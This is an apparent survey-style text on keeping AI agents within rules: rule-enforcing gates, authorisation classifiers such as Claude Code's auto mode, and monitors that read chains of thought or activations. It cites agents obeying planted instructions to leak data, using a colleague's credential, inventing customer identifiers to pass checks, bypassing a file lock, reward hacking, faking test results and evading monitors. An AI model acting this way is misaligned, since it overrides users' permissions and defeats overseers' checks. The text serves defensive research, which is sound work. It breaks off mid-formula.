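Someone who approves an agent's commands one at a time makes much the same decision over and over, with less attention each time. A written rule lets them decide once, in advance, and a program then applies that decision to every tool call. The program only has to determine whether the rule's conditions hold. Unlike a shield, it doesn't need a model of how the world responds to actions.

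*AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. For example, if a financial transaction (the trigger) exceeds a threshold amount (the condition), the user is asked to confirm it (the enforcement step).

### An assistant that sends emails and moves money

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which rules a gate can enforce and how much useful work it has to block in the process. The running example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money, under three rules:

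- It must not transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.
- It must not email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.

A gate can check the spending cap from its own records by keeping a running total for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant proposes four transfers to the same recipient.

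| Proposed transfer | Total if it goes through | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300 | allow | $300 |
| $150 | $450 | allow | $450 |
| $100 | $550 | block | $450 |
| $50 | $500 | allow | $500 |

The blocked transfer doesn't count towards the total because no money moved. The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't change. The revocation rule is simpler because the gate only has to record whether the user has revoked access. A gate enforces both rules exactly, whatever the agent is trying to do, but only as written, so this assistant could still send $500 to each of twenty recipients on the same day.

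The gate can look up the recipient on a list, but no record shows whether an email contains personal data. To apply the rule about personal data, a judge, usually a language model, has to estimate this from the text, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### Rules about what came before

Some actions are harmful only because of earlier steps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate whose rules can refer to those steps. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. People write the rules in Datalog, a logic language designed for querying databases.

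One rule blocks an email to an outside address if both an untrusted document and sensitive data may have influenced it. The gate checks for this influence by following the links back from the proposed email. Another rule stops a coding agent from publishing code until security scans have covered its latest edits. The check typically takes less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the email rule on an agent summarising a document that contained planted instructions to leak secrets. When the only protection was an instruction in the prompt not to leak data, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the gate, it leaked nothing in five trials. Five trials are very few, but the case for the gate doesn't depend on them, because a program that follows the rule can't release such an email.

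That guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate and the recorded facts are true. FORGE covers the tool calls of several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests, but not code that writes directly to a network connection. If a coding agent deletes a volume by running a command that sends a web request, a gate on tool calls receives only the text of the command, so its rules have to detect the deletion from that text. An extra link between events only makes the gate stricter, but a missing link leaves the gate without part of the history.

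### Rules that no gate can enforce

Ideally, a gate would stop every violation of a rule and never interfere with an agent that is following it. Ray proves that this is possible only if every violation happens at a definite moment and the gate can recognise that moment from its records and the proposed action.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" does not meet this condition. If the gate allows a payment the assistant proposes, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't take the money back. If the gate blocks the payment, it may stop one that someone would have confirmed a minute later. Waiting can't show that the rule has been broken, because the confirmation could always arrive later.

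A system that held the payment until confirmation could enforce the rule, but a gate has to allow or block the payment when the agent attempts it. A designer can often get a similar effect by requiring confirmation before payment instead of after. This doesn't work for duties such as telling a customer about a mistake, because a gate can't make the agent act.

Rules that a gate can enforce may still be hard to check for mistakes. A rule that can never block anything probably contains an error, so its author would like a program to find such rules in advance. Ray proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero. Such rules can imitate any computer program, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The problem becomes solvable if counters only go up, each is compared only with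 fixed numbers, and some other restrictions hold. The spending cap meets these restrictions because each day gets a new counter, so no counter has to be reset.

### The limits of a judge's information

For the rule about personal data, a designer has to trade misses against false blocks. Suppose a judge rates how suspicious each email is as high, medium or low, with the following invented results.

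| Score | Share of forbidden emails | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 25% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, its miss rate is 40% and its false-block rate is 5%. If it also blocks those with medium scores, the rates are 10% and 30%. To lower the miss rate to 5%, it must also block a random half of the low-scoring emails, which raises the false-block rate to 65%.

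No other way of using these scores does better, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics that Ray applies to gates. For any given information and miss rate, there is a lowest possible false-block rate. A second judge that reads the same text may bring the gate closer to this limit, but only new information, such as a record of who asked for the email, can lower the limit.

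Ray tested whether judges use such information. The test had 123 pairs, and the two versions in each pair contained the same action and the same text. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that sees only the action can't tell the versions apart. With the context included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and scored the other 108 as ties, and a half-billion-parameter model scored every pair as a tie. Deployed authorisation classifiers also depend on distinguishing the user's instructions from those in a tool's output.

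### Setting a threshold from too few examples

A designer usually picks a target miss rate and sets the judge's threshold using examples of known violations. Ray uses a method called conformal calibration, which works for any distribution of scores. It sorts the $n$ violating examples by score and puts the threshold at the $k$-th lowest, where

$$k = \lfloor (n+1) \times \text{target miss rate} \rfloor$$

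and the brackets mean rounding down. The gate blocks everything that scores at or above the threshold. If $k$ is zero, no threshold is safe enough and the gate blocks every action. A target of 5% therefore needs at least 19 violating examples, since $20 \times 0.05 = 1$.

Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks and encounter instructions planted in emails and files to divert them. Only 35 of the instructions were violations, and half of these went into each calibration. At a 5% target, 18 examples give $19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$, which rounds down to zero, so all 23 judges had to block everything. Even a perfect judge would have ended up with the same threshold, so this result doesn't measure how good the judges were.

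At a 10% target, the gate using Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed about 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The judges had little information because they received only the instructions, without the conversation or the tool calls. A different small model met the 10% target on 60 tool calls written for the study, with a false-block rate of only 3%. Error rates from someone else's benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how a gate will perform in a different setting.

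Long tasks need many more examples. Suppose the chance of any miss during a 20-step task must stay below 5%. Dividing that 5% equally allows 0.25% per step, for which the formula requires 399 violating examples. Calibrating on whole tasks instead of single steps avoids the division, but it needs recorded tasks similar to future ones.

The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the examples. Text written to mislead a judge breaks this assumption, though it can't affect the spending cap or the revocation rule, which don't use a judge.

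### What an agent does after a refusal

Recording an agent without a gate and counting which of its actions the gate would have blocked can fail to predict the gate's performance. Ray shows why by comparing two systems. In both, the agent proposes a suspicious action, and if the gate allows it, the next action is harmless. If the gate blocks it, the agent in one system does nothing harmful afterwards, while the agent in the other may propose a new violation. Recordings made without the gate look the same for both systems because they never include a blocked action.

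The difference affects how many harmless actions are blocked for the sake of safety. Suppose each suspicious action is harmful half the time and the judge can't tell which ones are. To eliminate all risk, the gate has to block one action in one system and two in the other, so on average it blocks half a harmless action in the first and one in the second.

Ray then ran a small agent on AgentDojo with a gate in place. The agent attempted 949 combinations of a task and a planted attack under each condition. The gates differed in both judge and threshold, so the comparison doesn't show which judge is better.

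| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks because it blocked most tool calls of any kind. In one group of 560 runs, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the strict gate still blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate had little downside, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

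In a rerun of 389 matched cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray explains that the agent takes a different path after a refusal, which can lead to another attack. Some of these cases may be chance, because repeated runs could differ even under the same conditions. The proof doesn't depend on them. To learn how an agent behaves with a gate, a designer has to test it with the gate running.

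### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents finish a task without breaking a rule. Two small open models handled simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In one version, the agent's model also acted as a verifier. It had the business's rules in its prompt and sent forbidden actions back to the agent for revision.

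Verification stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. After a block, the agents completed the task in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. In many of the violations, an agent invented a customer's identifier to get past an identity check. Verification also at least doubled the amount of text the models processed.

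This is weaker evidence about gates than it appears from the numbers, because the verifier was a fallible model rather than a program applying fixed rules. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. The 94% figure is also ambiguous, because the abstract gives it as a share of forbidden actions and the introduction as a share of episodes in which the verifier stepped in.

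Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, call this the most consequential finding about enforcement. They conclude that blocking individual unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely. They give the finding their lowest grade for certainty because it comes from a single, unreplicated study. The exact percentages could easily change with stronger models. The general conclusion is more likely to hold, because a gate only prevents certain actions, and whether the agent then finds a permitted way to finish depends on the agent.

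### When rules raise task success

A gate can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline benchmark whose tools carry out any properly formatted request, even if the airline's rules forbid it. An agent could cancel a non-refundable booking, receive no error and report success. In 78% of a small model's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

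Reddy and colleagues added four short programs that read the database before each change and blocked the change if it would break a rule. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

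In one task, the user tells a false story to get a cancellation that the rules don't allow. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The cancellation check reads the booking itself, so the user's story makes no difference.

Most of the benefit came from that check, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. A check on baggage was correct in only 2 of its 42 blocks. Both checks apply their rules with perfect consistency, so consistency is not evidence that a rule is right. In another task, the agent kept being refused, didn't find a permitted alternative, and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Part of the gain may come from the explanation given with each refusal rather than from the block.

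The checks didn't help in a simulated shop, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be chance, and a programming error in the checks explains most of it. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar pattern with three leading models of early 2026. FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% in the shop.

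Rules against planted instructions interfere more with ordinary work. On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter set of rules, which forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, reduced task completion to 33.2%. Office work often consists of reading a message from someone else and acting on it, so a rule based on where information came from blocks a lot of legitimate work. The airline's rules, by contrast, describe a correct result, and enforcing them moves the agent towards it.

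### A rules file and a gate

Many software teams write their rules in a text file that coding agents read at the start of a task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared such a file with a gate that blocked web requests forbidden by a list drawn up in advance. The study used four coding agents with their permission prompts switched off. In some sessions, three of the agents faced a temptation to cross a boundary. For example, a job's access token had expired, and a more powerful token lay in a file that the task didn't need, much as at PocketOS.

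Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 sessions behind the gate, and the gate blocked every attempt. Three of those sessions were without the rules file and two were with it. All five involved OpenCode, an agent program running a DeepSeek model. In one session it sent seven forbidden requests of different types, using more than one credential. When agents had no gate and a file without relevant rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 sessions.

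These numbers don't measure the effect of the rules file alone, because an error in Dhuri's script meant that sessions involving web requests always ran behind the gate, whether or not they had the file. The file may still have had some effect. OpenCode used the powerful token in all five sessions without the file. With the file, it tried to in only one of five, and the gate blocked the request.

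The file also unexpectedly made one agent perform worse. One line required that requests be safe to repeat and gave payments as an example, while another told agents to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, applied the line about repeated requests to parts of the software where the task hadn't asked for it. Its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests, and concedes that Codex CLI's reading is defensible. A gate avoids this kind of disagreement because it applies its rules the same way to every agent, but someone has to resolve the ambiguity when writing those rules.

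### Missing and mistranslated rules

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary language, and a language model can translate them into a formal one. Dantas and colleagues cite a test of translation into a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o's output was usually valid in form but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better. But a mistranslated rule doesn't look wrong, and a gate will enforce it as reliably as a correct one. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement.

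When no rule applies, the outcome depends on the designer's chosen default. A gate that allows whatever the rules don't mention will miss every hazard nobody thought of, while one that blocks it will stop harmless work until somebody adds a rule. The checks built by Reddy and colleagues lean towards allowing, and even let the agent's request through when a check crashes.

At PocketOS, a gate that enforced the ban on destructive git commands and allowed everything else would have let the deletion through. A gate that allowed only changes to web domains, the token's intended use, would have blocked it without any rule about volumes or databases.

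## A classifier that judges whether an action was authorised

A list of permitted changes protects users only if someone writes it before the agent starts, and most users never do. They just type a request, so the safety mechanism has to infer from the conversation what they have permitted. An authorisation classifier is a language model that makes this judgment for each action. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a classifier, and how well it works depends largely on what information it receives.

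Anthropic designed the classifier mainly for overeager agents, which pursue the user's goal by steps the user would not approve. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested how often current models do this. The study took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model continue each one, playing the user and the tools. In one situation, the service rejected the agent's credential while a colleague's working credential lay in a nearby file. The three models tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. In another situation, the user only asked questions, such as how to deploy the project. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. It also kept bypassing a lock on a file after the project's rules explicitly forbade this, while the other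 two models stopped.

### Three tiers and two stages

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described how auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. Tools that only read, such as file search, run without a check, as do commands the user has allowed through a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, because the user can review them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands through unchecked.

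The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model is instructed to err towards blocking and answers only yes or no. If the first stage flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on calls from its own employees' sessions, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
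|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged. By these figures, it released about 95% of the flagged harmless calls and 11% of the flagged overeager actions. False blocks fell from about 850 to 40, but the classifier missed roughly five more of the 52 overeager actions.

The test had only 52 cases, so the measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and these may be harder to detect.

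### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because the classifier might accept an agent's argument for a bad command, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it.

Claude Code also removes tool results from the classifier's input, since web pages and files can contain planted instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so most of the resistance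 came from the models themselves.

Removing tool results also removes any record of where a target's name came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Similarly, the classifier sees the command an agent used to look up a storage volume but not the result, so an agent's careful checking does little to affect the classifier's judgment.

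Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results, but this made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. A real model may use extra information badly, even though in theory that information cannot worsen the best achievable trade-off between misses and false blocks.

The classifier missed the fewest unauthorised actions when it read only tool calls, because it could not mistake anything in the user's messages for permission. However, it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, since it could not see the requests.

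### Mistakes about consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. The actions included deletions and force-pushes, which overwrite the shared history of a project's code. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier took this to cover a force-push. In other cases, it took the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent.

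Consent is probably harder to judge than risk because it depends on a particular conversation. A force-push is risky in almost any project, and a language model can learn that from its training data. Whether a particular user agreed to one depends on a few words that are usually much vaguer than the command. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

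Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, consent must be specific, so a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. The classifier is supposed to block some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks for them. To carry them out, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier therefore doesn't have to decide whether the user agreed to the most dangerous actions, which removes one source of error.

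### Facts about the environment

Some misses happen because the classifier lacks a fact about the project. The command `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted work, which could be a day of editing or nothing at all. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is private but may be a leak if it is public.

In a two-week exercise with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public, whether it contains uncommitted work, and where different kinds of data may go. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

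Part of that test used attacks that Apollo had kept from Anthropic. The improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The gain therefore extends beyond the examples Anthropic had worked with. But the test did not separate the effect of the added facts from the effect of the other changes, and Anthropic reported no false-block rate for it. The attacks were also more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% is not comparable with the 17% for real overeager actions.

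When facts are missing, most of the defaults favour blocking. The classifier trusts the project's folder and the repositories linked to it, and treats other destinations as external until the user lists them. If a company hasn't listed its own storage, the classifier blocks uploads to it, and the user can see the problem and fix it with a line of text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

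Other defaults are less cautious. The classifier treats a server with "prod" in its name as sensitive, but this doesn't protect a production database with an uninformative name. It also treats a repository as private unless its host, its name or the conversation indicates otherwise. This guards against code leaving the repository, but it could let confidential material into a repository that is actually public.

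### What happens after a block

After a block, Claude Code sends the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal. The agent therefore usually has to retry only once after a false block. Repeated blocks, such as three in a row, return the session to manual approval, or stop the agent if nobody is there to ask.

In practice, false blocks cluster, because a classifier that lacks a fact about a server will block every attempt to reach it. If false blocks were independent, a rate of 0.4% would produce three in a row only about once in 16 million attempts. Repeated blocks can therefore alert a person to a gap in the classifier's knowledge. But misses never trigger the fallback, and the people who take over may be less reliable than the classifier, as they were in Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers.

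### A stress test with an 81% miss rate

Independent researchers found a much higher miss rate in April 2026. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many targets they might cover and how much was at stake. Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets, surrounded by very similar forbidden ones. For example, the agent was allowed to cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`.

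The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unauthorised.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Missed | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

File edits account for part of the gap between 81% and 17%. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited those files directly. The classifier doesn't check such edits. This omission matters more for projects whose files control live systems than for ordinary source code.

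The choice of cases explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents that somebody had noticed, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. To tell these targets apart, the classifier would often need to know who owns a job or branch. That information is in the tool results, which Claude Code removes from the classifier's input. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, but the stress test shows how much removing the tool results can weaken protection.

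Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%. Almost all of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier blocked unauthorised restarts in production. The test used one agent model and ran each request once, in an artificial environment. It also preceded the changes Anthropic announced in August, so the current classifier may do better.

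### Running the command before judging it

A tool call also doesn't always show what a command does. The classifier can read a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but not one that was already in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of the paper's examples that file makes it delete the source code too.

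A system called Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damages a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows the results for their own approver.

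| What the approver reads | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the approver the conversation without the command's effects reduced harm but increased false blocks. Giving it the observed effects reduced both. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A predicted effect can be enough for the approver to identify a dangerous command but not enough for it to allow a harmless one.

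Wu and colleagues also compared Claude Code's own auto mode with a version in which Caper replaced its classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Both used a small OpenAI model as the judge, so the result reflects the information supplied to the judge rather than the quality of Anthropic's own classifier. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were closer, at 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper.

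Caper can undo only local changes, so it disconnects the isolated copy from the network. If the agent at PocketOS had run its deletion in that copy, Caper would have recorded an attempt to contact Railway but not what the volume held. The approver could then have judged the request only by whether anyone had asked for it.

### The same operation with and without permission

An action's observed effects don't show whether the user permitted it. *AuthorizationPairs*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether a judge can tell the difference (*Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario keeps the operation fixed and changes only the evidence of permission. For instance, a refund is allowed while an employee has delegated authority, but not after someone revokes it. A judge that always allows or always blocks gets half the cases wrong.

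Two of eight guardrail systems, Qwen3.5-27B (a general open model) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content rather than missing permission, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. A harder test used 1,215 requests from public examples of formal access rules.

| Judge | Forbidden requests allowed, of 448 | Lawful requests allowed, of 767 |
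|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard must both agree | 0 | 586 |

Adding gpt-oss-safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B prevented one wrong approval and blocked 171 more lawful requests. In either test, an action may also be blocked for reasons unrelated to permission. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed report in a set structure, it carried out no forbidden operations in one run, but 58 of the 80 blocks came from answers that the program couldn't read. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went through. Forcing the answers into a valid format raised the number of lawful operations that went through to 71, and the model still carried out no forbidden ones.

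These scores are far better than auto mode's in the stress test, even though the judges were small open models. The main reason is probably that the benchmark supplies the rules and the evidence of permission in writing with every request, which a coding agent's user rarely does. Even a clear limit, such as "don't push until I review", can disappear in a long session when Claude Code shortens the conversation to save space. For limits that must last, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that blocks the command or asks the user before the classifier runs.

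## Monitors that read a model's reasoning or activations

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives an agent's tool calls but no information about how the agent arrived at them. Some of that information is in the chain of thought, the reasoning that most leading models write before they act. Some is also in the activations, the thousands of numbers that a model's network computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. A monitor that reads either source can detect an intention or a doubt that doesn't show in the command, but it can't supply a fact that the agent lacks, such as what a storage volume holds.

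### Why a chain of thought is informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies, gives two reasons to expect that a model's chain of thought reveals something about its actual reasoning.

One reason monitors can learn from a model's written reasoning is that the model has to write to carry out long calculations. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and results flow only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a result from the last layer in a further step, the model has to write it down as a token and read it back. A calculation with more steps than there are layers must therefore pass through the text. People can usually read this text because models learn to write from human language and tend to use words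 in their ordinary meanings, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

The other is habit. Models often write down their reasoning even when they could do it without writing. When models exploited a flaw in how a task was scored, or obeyed instructions planted in a web page, they often wrote this in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that relies on this habit is less dependable because further training can change it.

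The argument from necessity applies best to harms that take planning, such as sabotage that has to stay hidden. Deleting a storage volume takes only one request. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially as people trust agents with more important work. A monitor could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if the agent had written beforehand that it was only guessing. But the agent did not have to write this, and a model may not mention a false belief it takes for granted.

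### What the reasoning adds to the actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Each evaluation needs an independent way to establish what the model did. In some, the researchers add a hint to a question, observe that the answer changes, and test whether a monitor can tell that the hint was the cause. Others use maths problems for which only a few theorems work, so experts can list the possible routes in advance. In coding tasks, a program can check whether the model cheated on the tests, and the monitor has to predict the result of that check.

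*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduces a score called g-mean². Its basic form multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final outputs. More time to think also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. The main exception was a test of whether models change their moral judgments to please the user, where even the reasoning revealed very little.

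Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", improved detection further. Most of the extra information was in the reasoning before the reply, and monitors that received only the reply improved less. When Crane questioned his agent after the deletion, he received a reply, the less informative part.

A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that its authorisation classifier got worse when it also read the agent's prose and tool results. OpenAI's monitors had to identify what a model was doing and why, which its reasoning can reveal. Whether the user permitted an action depends on the user's words, and an agent's account of them may repeat the agent's own misreading.

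A model's reasoning is also useful after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened (cited in Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

### What the method assumes about training and architecture

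Monitoring a model's reasoning works best if developers haven't trained the reasoning to look good. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer and leave the chain of thought unscored, so a model isn't penalised for writing "I'll fake the test result" in its reasoning, as it would be for writing it in its answer. If developers start penalising such sentences in the reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out and fake the result anyway.

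Korbak and colleagues describe several less direct ways to lose the information:

- The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people can affect the reasoning too.
- A penalty on length can teach a model to skip steps.
- Long training on results alone gives a model no reason to keep to readable English.

They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They don't recommend an absolute ban on training a model's reasoning, because some forms of that training might make models safer.

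OpenAI found that ordinary reinforcement learning did little to make models harder to monitor. Over two large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little, though two runs can't show what much longer training would do. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Larger models were harder to monitor, because they can do more of their reasoning in their activations. A smaller model that thinks for longer can perform nearly as well as a larger one that thinks briefly, and the smaller model is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

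*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a test that takes less work and might reveal a gradual loss of monitorability. A language model rates each chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Both ratings can fall before any monitor misses a real case.

The architecture can also change. Kahn reports that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, partly with "recurrent depth", a technique that runs some of the layers repeatedly. This lets a model take more steps between written words, which weakens the argument that it has to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points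 out that Pachocki co-wrote the position paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does have a chapter on monitorability.

OpenAI reports that Astra models could evade its monitors in tests that mostly instructed them to do so, though Astra was less likely than an earlier model to break safety restrictions. An independent review, reported by The Stack, found Astra's reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. According to the system card, quoted in the same article, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, which would have left any monitor that depended on them with little to analyze.

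A model that repeats layers can still write reasoning that is useful to a monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models built entirely from repeated layers. Monitors that read only the final answers did much worse than monitors that read the reasoning. In several examples from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, more repetition made the answers shorter, and they no longer mentioned a cue planted in the question, while the reasoning still mentioned it. But the researchers picked these examples by hand, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about Astra.

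### Training a linear probe

A monitor that reads activations doesn't need the model to write anything down. The simplest is a linear probe, which gives each number in the activations a weight and adds up the results. If a text has $n$ tokens and $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$ at one chosen layer, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

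Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The second formula turns the score into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and the probe raises an alarm if $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The weights come from labelled examples. Each example $i$ has a label $\ell_i$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and average activations $\bar{x}_i$. Training starts with all weights at zero and repeats the step

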